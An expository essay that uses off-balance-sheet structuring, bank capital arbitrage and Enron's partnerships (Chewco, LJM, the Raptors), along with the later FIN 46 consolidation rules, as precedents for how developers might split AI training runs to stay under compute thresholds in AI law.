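# Off-balance-sheet structuring and bank capital arbitrage as precedents for splitting AI training runs

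## How a rule with a threshold invites splitting

In off-balance-sheet structuring, a firm arranges its business so that it uses, or stands behind, assets and debts that it does not report as its own. Banks have a variant called regulatory capital arbitrage, in which they lower the capital that the rules require of them with little or no reduction in the risk they run. In both, a firm divides one activity into pieces and places some where a rule does not count them. Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, did this with partnerships. Commercial banks did it by selling loans to separate vehicles, and Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, did it with transactions around its reporting dates. Accountants and supervisors responded by changing which pieces a firm has to count together, and firms then restructured around the new rules.

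Similarly, some AI laws now place duties on a model's developer once training exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations, and a developer could in principle split the training to stay under that number. Finance has decades of experience with this problem, which AI law almost entirely lacks. How much of that experience carries over depends on how similar the rules are.

### Unit, measure and line

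A threshold rule has three parts. The unit is what the rule applies to, such as a firm, a loan, a cash deposit or an AI model. The measure is the quantity added up for each unit, such as debt, risk-weighted assets, dollars or operations. The line is the value of the measure at which the duties start. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, draw nearly the same distinction for AI. They ask policymakers to decide separately which models could pose a risk, which metric corresponds to the relevant feature of those models, and at what value of the metric the risk begins. One of their comparisons is the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on an online platform (the unit) once its average monthly users in the EU (the measure) reach 45 million (the line).

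Splitting exploits how a rule defines the unit it measures, though arguments about such rules tend to concern where the threshold is set. Suppose a town requires a fire inspection for every warehouse larger than 1,000 square metres. An owner who wants 1,800 square metres of storage can build two warehouses of 900 side by side. He can store as much as in a single warehouse, and a fire would spread in much the same way, but neither building needs an inspection. If the town lowers the threshold to 800, he can build three warehouses of 600. The town would do better to change the unit from "a warehouse" to "all the warehouses of one owner on one site", although it would then have to decide how to treat a second building that belongs to the owner's brother.

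Splitting is worthwhile only under two conditions. The unit that the rule measures must be smaller than the activity the town wanted to reach, which here is storage on that yard. The pieces must also still work together at an acceptable cost, which here is an extra wall or two. If the owner had needed one hall for a very long machine, the inspection would have cost less than the split.

### One balance sheet, with and without a subsidiary

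A balance sheet lists what a firm owns (its assets) and how it paid for them. Lenders supplied part of the money (debt) and the owners supplied the rest (equity), so assets always equal debt plus equity. Leverage is the extent to which a firm relies on borrowing, often measured as debt divided by equity. A highly leveraged firm is fragile. If it has 100 of assets and only 10 of equity, a 10 percent fall in the value of its assets wipes out the equity. Lenders and rating agencies watch the ratio, which gives a firm a reason to show less debt.

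Alder, an invented company, has power plants worth 90. It has also put 10 into a wholly owned subsidiary, Birch, which borrowed 90 and bought a pipeline for 100.

| | Alder, with Birch left out | Birch alone | Alder and Birch consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and pipeline | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Stake in Birch | 10 | – | – |
| Total assets | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| Debt | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Equity | 40 | 10 | 40 |
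| Debt divided by equity | 1.5 | 9 | 3.75 |

Consolidation means reporting a parent and the entities it controls as if they were one firm. The accountant replaces the single entry for Alder's stake with Birch's entire pipeline and debt, and cancels anything the two companies owe each other. Equity stays at 40, because Birch's 10 of equity is the same money as Alder's stake. Alder's reported leverage rises from 1.5 to 3.75, although nobody has bought, sold or borrowed anything. If Alder has promised to repay Birch's lenders if Birch fails, the 60 of debt in the first column understates what Alder may have to pay.

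A parent company normally has to consolidate a wholly owned subsidiary. A firm that prefers the first column therefore needs an entity that does its work without counting as its subsidiary, and the usual choice is a special-purpose entity (SPE). The Joint Forum, an international group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, describes an SPE in its *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009) as a legal entity that a firm, called the sponsor, has had created, typically limited to acquiring and financing specific assets or liabilities. Many SPEs are also "bankruptcy remote", meaning the sponsor's creditors cannot reach the SPE's assets if the sponsor fails.

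In *The Uses and Abuses of Structured Finance*, Kavanagh (2003) uses car loans to illustrate the choice. She was a risk consultant and wrote the paper after Enron's collapse to defend structured finance. General Motors' lending arm, GMAC, needed money to lend to car buyers. It could borrow against its existing car loans, which kept both the loans and the new debt in its accounts. Or it could sell the loans to a special-purpose entity (SPE), which issued securities to investors and paid them from the car buyers' instalments. In that case, neither the loans nor the securities appeared in GMAC's accounts.

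Kavanagh calls the distinction "really only one of accounting", but in her own example it also changes the investors' risk, since those in the second arrangement no longer depend on General Motors staying solvent. She also lists the conditions an SPE generally had to meet to stay off the sponsor's books: equity outside the sponsor's control (by convention 3 percent of the assets, until the rules changed after Enron), no control of the SPE by the sponsor or its managers, and an effective transfer of the risks and rewards of the assets. All of these are attempts to define where one unit ends and the next begins. The special-purpose subsidiaries she describes, such as an insurance company that a manufacturer sets up to insure itself, are not separated in this way. Their parents usually own and control them, and in her energy-trading examples the parents' accounts show the subsidiaries' operations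 in full.

### What a bank gains from a smaller balance sheet

A bank's capital ratio is its capital, mostly shareholders' equity, divided by its assets, each weighted for risk. A safe government bond may be weighted at zero and a business loan at its full value. Supervisors set a minimum ratio so that losses fall on the bank's owners before they reach its depositors.

Under a minimum capital requirement of 8 percent, a bank must hold 8 of capital against a fully weighted loan of 100. If the loan earns the bank 1 a year after all costs, shareholders make 12.5 percent on their 8. If the bank could hold the same loan with 4 of capital and borrow the other 4 at 5 percent interest, the profit would fall to 0.8, but the return on capital would rise to 20 percent. Shareholders gain as long as the loan performs, but the bank has half as much capital to absorb the loss if it doesn't.

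A bank can meet the capital minimum by raising capital or by having fewer assets that count. SPEs serve the second purpose. The Joint Forum lists better-looking capital ratios and regulatory capital itself among sponsors' motives, along with cheaper funding and risk transfer. These motives varied in strength from place to place. American firms could remove assets from their balance sheets more easily than European firms could, while European capital rules followed the accounts less closely. Because a bank is subject to both an accounting standard and a capital rule, a vehicle treated as separate from the bank under one may still be treated as part of it under the other.

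### Training runs and their compute

The AI models that these laws address each consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The whole sequence of these steps, repeated an enormous number of times, is called a training run. Most of the computation usually happens in a first phase, called pre-training, which uses broad data. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material.

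Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is different from the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations running at its rated speed for a week.

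For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, explain the 6. Running one token forward through the model costs roughly two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice that, so four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

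6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The EU AI Act's threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is about 130 times higher. The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that grow with the length of the text, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models P counts only the parameters used.

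Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If the number of chips changed during the run, the European Commission allows the developer to calculate each period separately and add the results. A run split among five data centres, or across two years, therefore still has a well-defined total, but calculating it requires somebody with all the figures and a reason to add them. The estimate is also imprecise. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

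### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Compute offers a rough forecast. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler describe the inference as a chain from compute to error to capability to risk, and concede that every link is imperfect.

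Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model or the data. Since more compute costs more money, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. At an optimistic rental price for chips, Heim and Koessler estimate hardware costs of about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run.

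Training compute has become a less reliable predictor of a model's capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports research finding that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model can also do better by spending more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, with illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 in a system that reasons at length or samples many answers. It finds that none of the regimes it surveys attaches a duty to this later use of compute, but it would still keep training compute as a first screen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024)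 calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk but also gives it a place in regulation, so long as it does not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who cuts training compute, with the same algorithms, gets a weaker and so less risky model. That holds for a developer who trains less, but one who splits a run may perform all the same operations and change only which ones are counted together. Whether the result is weaker then depends on how well the pieces recombine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also considers the thresholds difficult to circumvent, but mentions proposals to monitor compute below them for signs of structuring or outsourcing. Structuring is the banking term for breaking up cash deposits so that each stays under a reporting threshold. By analogy, compute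 structuring is dividing a training workload so that each piece stays below a compute threshold.

### Four ways to split

A firm can divide an activity by legal entity, by contract, by time or by product. The last column of the table is hypothetical.

| Split by | Example from finance | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Enron's partnerships; banks' commercial paper vehicles | Two related companies each carry out part of a run |
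| Contract | A bank sells loans but agrees to bear some of the losses | A developer pays an outside firm to train and takes over the result |
| Time | Lehman's transactions around reporting dates; cash deposits on successive days | A run stops below the line and resumes months later |
| Product | A bank cuts one pool of loans into several securities | Several specialised models do the work of one general model |

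A sponsor gains little from setting up a separate company if it loses the use of the assets, so most real arrangements also include a contract that ties the company back to the sponsor, such as a guarantee, a lease, a credit line or an agreement to buy back the assets. These contracts are often the best evidence that the pieces belong to one activity.

SPEs have ordinary lawful uses, such as financing a single power plant or spreading the risk of hurricane damage. After the 2008 crisis, the Joint Forum wrote that using them "is not inherently problematic". Whether splitting is lawful depends on the rule. In the United States, it is a crime to break up cash deposits to avoid a report, but a firm that moves assets into an entity that truly passes the accounting test for separateness has followed the rule as written.

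## Enron: partnerships kept off the books by a three percent stake

Enron built a series of partnerships around the convention that an SPE could stay off its sponsor's books if outside equity made up at least 3 percent of its assets. One of them, Chewco, fell short, and when Enron corrected the mistake in 2001, its reported debt rose by more than $500 million for each year from 1997 to 2000. Several later vehicles nominally met the requirement, and Enron used them to keep losses out of its reported earnings.

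Much of the detail comes from *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), in which a committee of Enron's own board examined the company's dealings with partnerships that its employees ran. The committee's lawyers went through more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people, but the committee could not compel testimony. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, declined to answer most of its questions, as did Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, who worked for him. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, showed the committee only some of its papers.

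### The test

Enron was growing by buying or building assets, such as pipelines and power plants, that would earn little in their first years. Borrowing to pay for them would have risked a lower credit rating, and Enron's energy trading depended on an investment-grade rating. Issuing new shares would have lowered its earnings per share. Enron instead brought outside investors into separate entities, which could borrow on their own, often with an Enron guarantee.

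US accounting rules presumed that a company should consolidate any entity in which it had a controlling financial interest. As Powers and colleagues describe the rules of the late 1990s, a sponsor could overcome that presumption for an SPE if an independent owner controlled the SPE and made a substantive investment in it that stayed at risk for as long as the transaction lasted. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the accounts of listed companies, treated 3 percent of the SPE's total capital as the minimum investment.

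"At risk" meant that the owner could lose the money. An investment did not count if someone guaranteed it or promised the owner a fixed return. Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, gave Congress a similar summary in December 2001. According to the trade publication Hart Energy, he added that the sponsor had to sell the assets to the SPE and legally isolate them from itself.

An SPE with assets of 100 could therefore owe 97 to lenders and still stay off its sponsor's balance sheet. The SEC staff described 3 percent as a minimum and said the right level depended on the facts of each case. The test for control had no numerical threshold, so accountants had to judge control from the rights that the agreements gave each investor.

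### JEDI and Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called Joint Energy Development Investment, or JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not consolidate it. Enron reported its share of JEDI's gains and losses but kept JEDI's debt off its own balance sheet.

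Four years later Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership but believed the fund would not invest in both at once, so Enron agreed to buy CalPERS out of JEDI for $383 million. Without a new partner to replace the fund, Enron would have had to consolidate JEDI.

The new partner was Chewco. Fastow proposed to manage it himself, but lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders. Kopper, who was not a senior officer, became the manager instead.

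In November 1997 two banks lent Chewco the entire purchase price, with Enron's guarantee. Chewco had no equity, and the Enron employees working on the deal knew this did not satisfy the test. They planned to have a compliant structure by the end of the year. They sought outside investors but found none, and by 30 December had assembled the following.

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount ($ million) | Where it came from |
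|---|---|---|
| Loan | 240 | Barclays Bank, with a guarantee from Enron |
| Advance | 132 | JEDI, the partnership Chewco was buying into |
| Equity | 11.5 | About 11.4 from Barclays through two intermediate companies; about 0.1 from Kopper |
| Total | 383.5 | |

Three percent of $383.5 million is $11.5 million, so the equity just met the minimum, but nearly all of it was borrowed. Barclays advanced the $11.4 million to two companies called Big River and Little River, which passed it on to Chewco. The documents resembled loan agreements but were titled "certificates" and "funding agreements", and they required the companies to pay "yield" rather than interest. This allowed Barclays to treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say this was not unusual in SPE financing at the time.

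Chewco's structure failed because Barclays also wanted security. It required Big River and Little River to set aside $6.6 million in cash and pledge it for repayment. JEDI supplied that cash as well. It had recently sold one of its businesses, Chewco's share of the proceeds was $16.6 million, and Enron agreed in a letter that Chewco could use part of this to fund the reserve accounts. Barclays could not lose the portion of its $11.4 million that the cash secured, so that portion was not at risk:

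Equity required: 3% × 383.5 = 11.5

Equity at risk: 11.5 − 6.6 = 4.9

4.9 ÷ 383.5 ≈ 1.3%

Even this is generous to Enron, because it counts as equity both the Barclays advances and the $125,000 from Kopper, who worked for Enron. Without Kopper's money, Chewco's outside equity would have been slightly under 3 percent even if Barclays had asked for no collateral.

Whether Chewco met the control condition is less clear. Kopper ran its general partner, the partner that normally manages a partnership. In December he transferred his interest in Chewco's other partner to a friend, and a new partnership agreement placed modest limits on his authority. Powers and colleagues thought these changes might have been enough to meet the condition. They also doubted that Kopper's control would have counted as Enron's, since he was fairly junior.

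The $6.6 million shortfall meant that about $700 million of debt belonged in Enron's accounts. If an outside investor had put that amount at risk, and the accountants had accepted the control arrangements, Enron could have left JEDI out while still guaranteeing the $240 million loan. Enron had a strong incentive to satisfy the test, but the committee could not find out why it failed to, because the people who could have explained declined to speak. Enron bought Chewco's interest in March 2001, and Kopper and his friend received more than $10 million in all on their $125,000 investment.

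### The restatement

Enron consolidated JEDI after that purchase but did not restate its earlier financial statements. In late October 2001, after press reports about the partnerships, the board asked for a briefing on Chewco. Enron's staff and lawyers then reviewed the documents and found those on the reserve accounts. Enron and Andersen agreed that Chewco should have been consolidated from November 1997, and that JEDI therefore had to be consolidated too, because keeping it off Enron's books depended on its having an independent partner.

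On 8 November Enron announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997. The restatement also covered an entity belonging to LJM1, a partnership that Fastow set up in 1999. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Part due to Chewco and JEDI | Debt added | Reduction in shareholders' equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 28 | 711 | 258 |
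| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 133 | 561 | 391 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 153 | 685 | 710 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 91 | 628 | 754 |

The restatement cut Enron's reported net income over the four years by $508 million, or about 19 percent. Chewco and JEDI account for $405 million of that, or 80 percent, the same share Hart Energy gave in its report of the December hearing. They also account for all of the added debt. The debt and equity columns show balances, so adding them across years would count the same money several times.

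Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Powers and colleagues say that the restatement and other announcements that autumn destroyed investors' trust in the company, but they had no mandate to investigate the causes of the bankruptcy and did not try to.

### A hedge that Enron paid for with its own shares

Enron had used Chewco to keep debt off its books. It used LJM1 and its larger successor, LJM2, mainly to support its reported profit. Fastow managed both partnerships while remaining Enron's chief financial officer.

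The first transaction concerned Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had bought 5.4 million of its shares for $10 million in 1998. Rhythms went public in April 1999, and by May the stake was worth about $300 million. Enron could not sell before the end of the year, and it had to report every rise or fall in the shares as profit or loss. It therefore wanted a hedge, a contract under which another party would cover the loss if the price fell. But the stake was so large, and the stock so hard to trade, that it was virtually impossible to hedge on the market.

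Fastow and Glisan proposed to create the other party themselves. Enron transferred 3.4 million of its own shares to LJM1 in exchange for a $64 million IOU. LJM1 passed 1.6 million of those shares and $3.75 million in cash to a new SPE called Swap Sub. Swap Sub then gave Enron a put option, the right to sell it the Rhythms shares at $56 each in June 2004.

Swap Sub did not have the equity the test required. It held Enron shares whose sale Enron had restricted for four years, and after a discount for this restriction they were worth about $80 million. Swap Sub's assets therefore totaled about $84 million, while its liability to Enron under the option was $104 million, so its equity was about minus $20 million. Without the discount, the shares would have been worth about $130 million and Swap Sub would have appeared solvent. Powers and colleagues suspect that Andersen's team left out the discount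 when it approved the structure, since some of the firm's calculations omitted it. Correcting the error reduced Enron's net income by $95 million for 1999 and $8 million for 2000, which accounts for the rest of the income reduction in the table.

Even with enough outside equity, the hedge would have had a deeper flaw, because it paid out in the company's own shares. Suppose Alder, the invented company from the earlier balance sheet, owns start-up shares worth 50. It gives a vehicle 50 of its own newly issued shares, and the vehicle promises to cover any fall in the value of the start-up shares, which then drops to 20. An outside insurer would cover the loss of 30 with its own money, but the vehicle can only hand back 30 worth of the shares Alder gave it.

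Alder's income statement now shows a loss of 30 on the start-up and a gain of 30 on the hedge, so reported profit does not change. Alder has still lost 30, and no outside party has covered the loss. If Alder's share price also halves, the vehicle has only 25 left, which is less than the 30 it owes Alder.

Accounting rules generally bar a company from treating a rise in its own share price as income. Enron had already got around this rule through JEDI, which held 12 million Enron shares. Enron recorded $126 million from their appreciation in the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the shares fell a year later, it did not record its part of the loss, about $90 million. The hedging vehicles relied on Enron's share price more broadly, because a higher price increased the losses they could absorb on paper.

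### The Raptors

In 2000 Enron and LJM2 created four more vehicles, known as the Raptors, to hedge a large group of Enron's investments. LJM2 had about 50 investors, including affiliates of several large banks, and put $30 million into each Raptor. Under a 3 percent test, $30 million is enough outside equity for a vehicle with up to $1 billion in assets.

The first Raptor used an SPE called Talon. Enron gave Talon shares and rights to receive shares, worth about $537 million at market prices. Enron valued them at 35 percent less because Talon could not sell or hedge them for three years. Talon gave Enron a $400 million IOU. Talon's documents did not include an understanding that it would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received $41 million or a 30 percent annualized return, whichever was greater.

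Enron funded that payment by buying a put option on its own shares from Talon for $41 million. The option would pay off only if Enron's share price fell, and Powers and colleagues could find no commercial reason for Enron to buy it. Enron and Talon settled the option early, Talon returned $4 million to Enron, and LJM2 received the $41 million. The accounts recorded the payment as a profit on LJM2's investment, so the original $30 million still appeared as equity at risk. Fastow told LJM2's investors that they had already received their money back with a return.

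The hedging started only after this. Talon agreed to pay Enron for any future losses on a set of investments totalling about $734 million, and to receive any gains. Enron and LJM2 reached agreement on many of the contracts in mid-September 2000 but dated all of them 3 August. Shares of Avici Systems, one of the companies covered, reached a record high of $162.50 that day. They had fallen to $95 by the end of September, and the earlier date allowed Enron to offset nearly $75 million of losses. The committee found no direct evidence of why Enron and LJM2 chose that date.

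The second and fourth Raptors followed the same design. The third held shares in the New Power Company, an Enron affiliate, and hedged Enron's exposure to that company. If New Power's shares fell, the vehicle would owe more and have less to pay with. The shares went public at $21 in October 2000 and were below $10 by mid-November.

Enron's own shares and many of the hedged investments then fell together. By March 2001, two of the Raptors owed Enron about $500 million more than they could pay, and Enron was about to report the shortfall as a loss. Its managers let the stronger Raptors support the weaker ones and added more than $800 million in rights to Enron shares. As a result, Enron recorded a loss of $36.6 million for the quarter instead of $504 million.

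Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion from the third quarter of 2000 through the third quarter of 2001, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculate that it would have reported $429 million without the Raptors. For the last quarter of 2000, Enron reported a profit of $286 million, but without them it would have reported a loss of $176 million.

Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001. On 16 October it announced a resulting charge of $544 million after tax ($710 million before) and a reduction of $1.2 billion in shareholders' equity. About $1 billion of that reduction corrected a bookkeeping error, and the other $200 million came from closing the Raptors. Enron had given the Raptors shares and rights to shares in exchange for IOUs and had counted the IOUs as assets, which raised its equity. It should have deducted them from equity, because the Raptors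 had not yet paid for the shares.

### Sales that Enron later reversed

Enron also sold assets to the LJM partnerships, often just before a reporting period ended. It sold them interests in seven assets near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, and later bought back five. LJM made a profit on each of these deals, even when the asset appeared to have lost value.

One of the seven was a stake in a company building a power plant at Cuiabá in Brazil. Enron owned 65 percent of the company and could appoint three of its four directors. In September 1999 it sold LJM1 a 13 percent stake and the right to appoint one director for $11.3 million. Enron took the position that it no longer controlled the company and stopped consolidating it. This changed the accounting for a related gas contract, and Enron recorded $65 million of income from that contract in the second half of the year. LJM1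 never appointed its director. Enron bought the stake back in 2001 for $14.4 million, although the project had run into serious trouble.

If Enron had promised in advance to protect LJM1 from loss, LJM1's stake was never at risk and Enron should have continued to consolidate the company. One employee told the committee that Fastow had described a clear understanding that Enron would buy the stake back if it found no other buyer. Others gave ordinary business reasons for the repurchase. The committee could not determine whether Enron had made this promise, and it found only "some evidence" of such promises in three of the LJM deals.

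In another case, Enron owned half of the certificates issued by a trust called Yosemite and decided to cut its holding to 10 percent before the end of 1999 so that it would not have to disclose them in a footnote to its accounts. According to the contracts, Enron sold certificates to LJM2 on 29 December, and LJM2 resold them the next day to an affiliate of another Enron partnership. But the transaction appears to have taken place on 28 February 2000. LJM2 received a fee of at least $100,000 for holding the certificates so briefly.

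### Who knew and who approved

Enron's board approved the guarantee for Chewco's loan after Fastow described Chewco as unaffiliated with Enron. His diagram included $11 million of equity but not its source. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that any director other than Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, knew of Kopper's role. Skilling said he believed he had mentioned it to the board.

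The directors knew much more about the LJM partnerships. They knew Fastow had a conflict of interest but let him run both, relying on other executives and board committees to review the transactions. The committees' annual reviews reportedly lasted ten to fifteen minutes. When managers presented the first Raptor in May 2000, their list of risks began with "accounting scrutiny". Notes on the presentation, apparently by the board's secretary, read: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". The board approved the plan the next day. The investigating committee found no sign that managers told the board about the third Raptor or the March 2001 rescue.

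Only Powers and Troubh endorsed the criticism of the board, because Winokur had chaired its finance committee. They concluded that the directors had failed in their oversight, but accepted that managers had kept important information from the board.

Andersen audited Enron's accounts and also advised on the partnerships, for which it charged $5.7 million on top of its regular audit fees. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the auditors knew in 1997 that a large bank had supplied $11.4 million to Chewco but did not know about the cash collateral. The committee could neither confirm nor disprove this, but Andersen's papers showed that it knew about JEDI's $16.6 million payment, which was the source of the collateral.

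Andersen has no similar defence for the Raptors, because its accountants helped design them and, in the committee's view, could understand all their critical features. Its partners discussed serious concerns about LJM among themselves on 5 February 2001. Two of them met the board's audit committee a week later, but there is no evidence that they raised those concerns.

Enron's outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, drew up the contracts for many of the transactions, including the letter that allowed Chewco to fund the reserve accounts. In August 2001 an Enron accountant, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron asked the same law firm to look into her warning and agreed with it that the review would not question the accounting. The firm reported in October that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation. Troubh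 and Winokur do not blame the lawyers for the accounting, but say they should have pressed for clearer disclosure. (Powers did not join in that judgment, because the firm was a major donor to the law school where he was dean.)

Enron disclosed that the LJM partnerships existed and gave many of the sums involved. In its 2001 statement to shareholders, it reported contracts through the four Raptors with a combined face value of about $2.1 billion, but did not mention that two of the Raptors had paid LJM2 $82 million before they began hedging. An attentive reader could have learned that the transactions were large, but not their purpose.

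### Was Enron an exception?

Like Kavanagh, Herdman defended structured finance after the collapse. Hart Energy reports his testimony that SPEs are common, can lower the cost of borrowing, and expose lenders to less risk when the assets are properly isolated and a third party controls them. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002) is the record of a hearing on the Powers findings. The committee's chairman, Billy Tauzin, said at the hearing that he hoped Enron was "an aberration", and he blamed its managers for ignoring accounting principles that other American corporations tend to follow.

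Tauzin's description fits Chewco and Swap Sub. Both lacked the required equity at risk, and Andersen eventually agreed that Enron should have consolidated them. The self-dealing also went well beyond ordinary finance. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and one deal turned $25,000 from his family's foundation into $4.5 million in about two months.

The Raptors fit it less well, because Enron worked hard to meet the test. It arranged for LJM2's $30 million to stay in each vehicle as equity, and Andersen had Enron recheck the 3 percent whenever a Raptor took on a new hedge. Powers and colleagues believe the accounting was probably wrong anyway, since LJM2 had little money left at risk after receiving its $41 million, but they call the rules unclear on several of the points they object to. They describe LJM2's returns as payment for having "lent its name to a vehicle" that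 allowed Enron to get around the rules.

Chewco's practice of labeling the same money a loan for the bank and equity for the sponsor was common outside Enron. Neither investigation established how many other companies used the 3 percent test in a similar way. The Powers committee looked only at Enron's dealings with its employees' partnerships, and Tauzin gave no evidence for his contrast between Enron and other corporations. At the same hearing, his colleague Peter Deutsch asked whether there were "other Enrons out there".

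Better auditing could have caught Chewco in 1997, because the reserve accounts were in the documents. But if Chewco had raised another $6.6 million of genuine outside money, and the auditors had also accepted its control arrangements, it would have passed the test even with Enron guaranteeing most of its debt. Bringing that version onto Enron's balance sheet would have required a different test, which accountants introduced after the collapse in a rule known as FIN 46.

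## How accountants rewrote the consolidation test after Enron and again after 2008

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, replaced the 3 percent convention in January 2003 with Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46). It issued a revised version, FIN 46(R), that December. Thomas Ratcliffe, writing in the *Journal of Accountancy*, traces both to concern about the debt that Enron had left off its balance sheet. Under the new rule, whoever stood to bear most of a vehicle's losses or receive most of its gains had to consolidate it. Within months, banks were selling outsiders just enough of the losses to keep the vehicles off their own books. After the 2008 crisis, FASB changed the test again, replacing the calculation of who bore the risk with a judgment about who had power over the vehicle.

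### Which entities the rule covered

Votes normally show who controls a company, but they show little if a vehicle's founding contracts already fix what it will do, or if its shareholders have invested so little that somebody else bears nearly all the risk. FASB called such an entity a variable interest entity (VIE). The conditions appear in FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), which prints the FIN 46(R) wording next to later changes. An entity is a VIE if its equity at risk is too small to finance its activities without further support from somebody who would share the losses. It is also a VIE if its equity investors, as a group, lack the power to direct its main activities, the obligation to absorb its losses or the right to its remaining profits. The same applies if it works almost entirely for one investor but gives that investor disproportionately few votes.

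FASB also tightened the definition of equity. An investor's money does not count as equity at risk if the vehicle, or anyone else involved in it, lent the investor that money or paid it to them as a fee. This rule would have excluded nearly all of Chewco's equity, which Barclays had financed. It would probably also have excluded LJM2's stake in the first Raptor, because LJM2 got its money back before the hedging began.

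Edward Trott, a FASB member, explained the reasoning to the international accounting board in a 2006 presentation, *Consolidation (Including Special Purpose Entities)*. If votes do not show who controls an entity, Trott (2006) suggests looking for whoever gains or loses depending on how it performs. FASB adds that people who finance an entity are unlikely to let an owner with little money invested make decisions against their interests. A stake that gains or loses with the entity is called a variable interest. The entity's assets usually create the gains and losses, and its equity, debt and guarantees absorb them.

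In one of Trott's examples, a company wants a building without the debt. A separate lessor borrows the money, buys the building and rents it to the company. The company promises to cover any fall in the building's value and receives any rise. Because the company bears all the risk of the building's price, it must consolidate the lessor even if it owns no part of it.

The same logic applied well beyond SPEs. Trott told the international board that suppliers, franchised dealers and joint ventures could be VIEs, which surprised many American companies. A home builder might have to consolidate a land developer because it had paid a nonrefundable 5 percent fee for an option on the developer's lots. Tim Reason of the finance magazine *CFO* described a company that had $27.4 million at risk in land-option deposits but had put almost nine times that amount on its balance sheet.

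### Calculating the expected losses

FIN 46(R) required a VIE's primary beneficiary to consolidate it. The primary beneficiary was the party that would absorb a majority of the VIE's expected losses, receive a majority of its expected residual returns, or both. If one party had most of the losses and another had most of the returns, the party with the losses consolidated. It had to consolidate the whole VIE, even if it bore only 51 percent of the expected losses.

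"Expected losses" measure how far outcomes fall below the average, so even an entity that has always been profitable has them, as Deloitte's *C.2 Definitions of Expected Losses and Expected Residual Returns* explains. If the average cash flow across all scenarios is $800,000, a scenario that yields $760,000 is a $40,000 shortfall. Expected residual returns are the corresponding amounts above the average.

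Deloitte's *C.3 How to Calculate Expected Losses and Expected Residual Returns* describes a four-step calculation. The company first separates whatever creates the risk from whatever absorbs it. It then lists possible outcomes, weights them by probability to find the average, and adds up the weighted shortfalls. It also discounts future amounts to their present value.

Suppose a bank sponsors a vehicle called Cedar, which holds loans of 1,000 funded by short-term debt. The bank has promised to cover any loss on the loans. The table leaves out interest and discounting, and its last two rows show who pays after a change described below.

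| | Ordinary year | Bad year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Loss on the loans | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Compared with the average loss of 3 | 3 better | 7 worse | 97 worse |
| Outside investor pays | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Bank pays | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Average loss: (0.79 × 0) + (0.20 × 10) + (0.01 × 100) = 3

Expected losses: (0.20 × 7) + (0.01 × 97) = 2.37

As long as the bank covers every loss, it absorbs all of the 2.37 and must put Cedar's 1,000 of loans on its own balance sheet.

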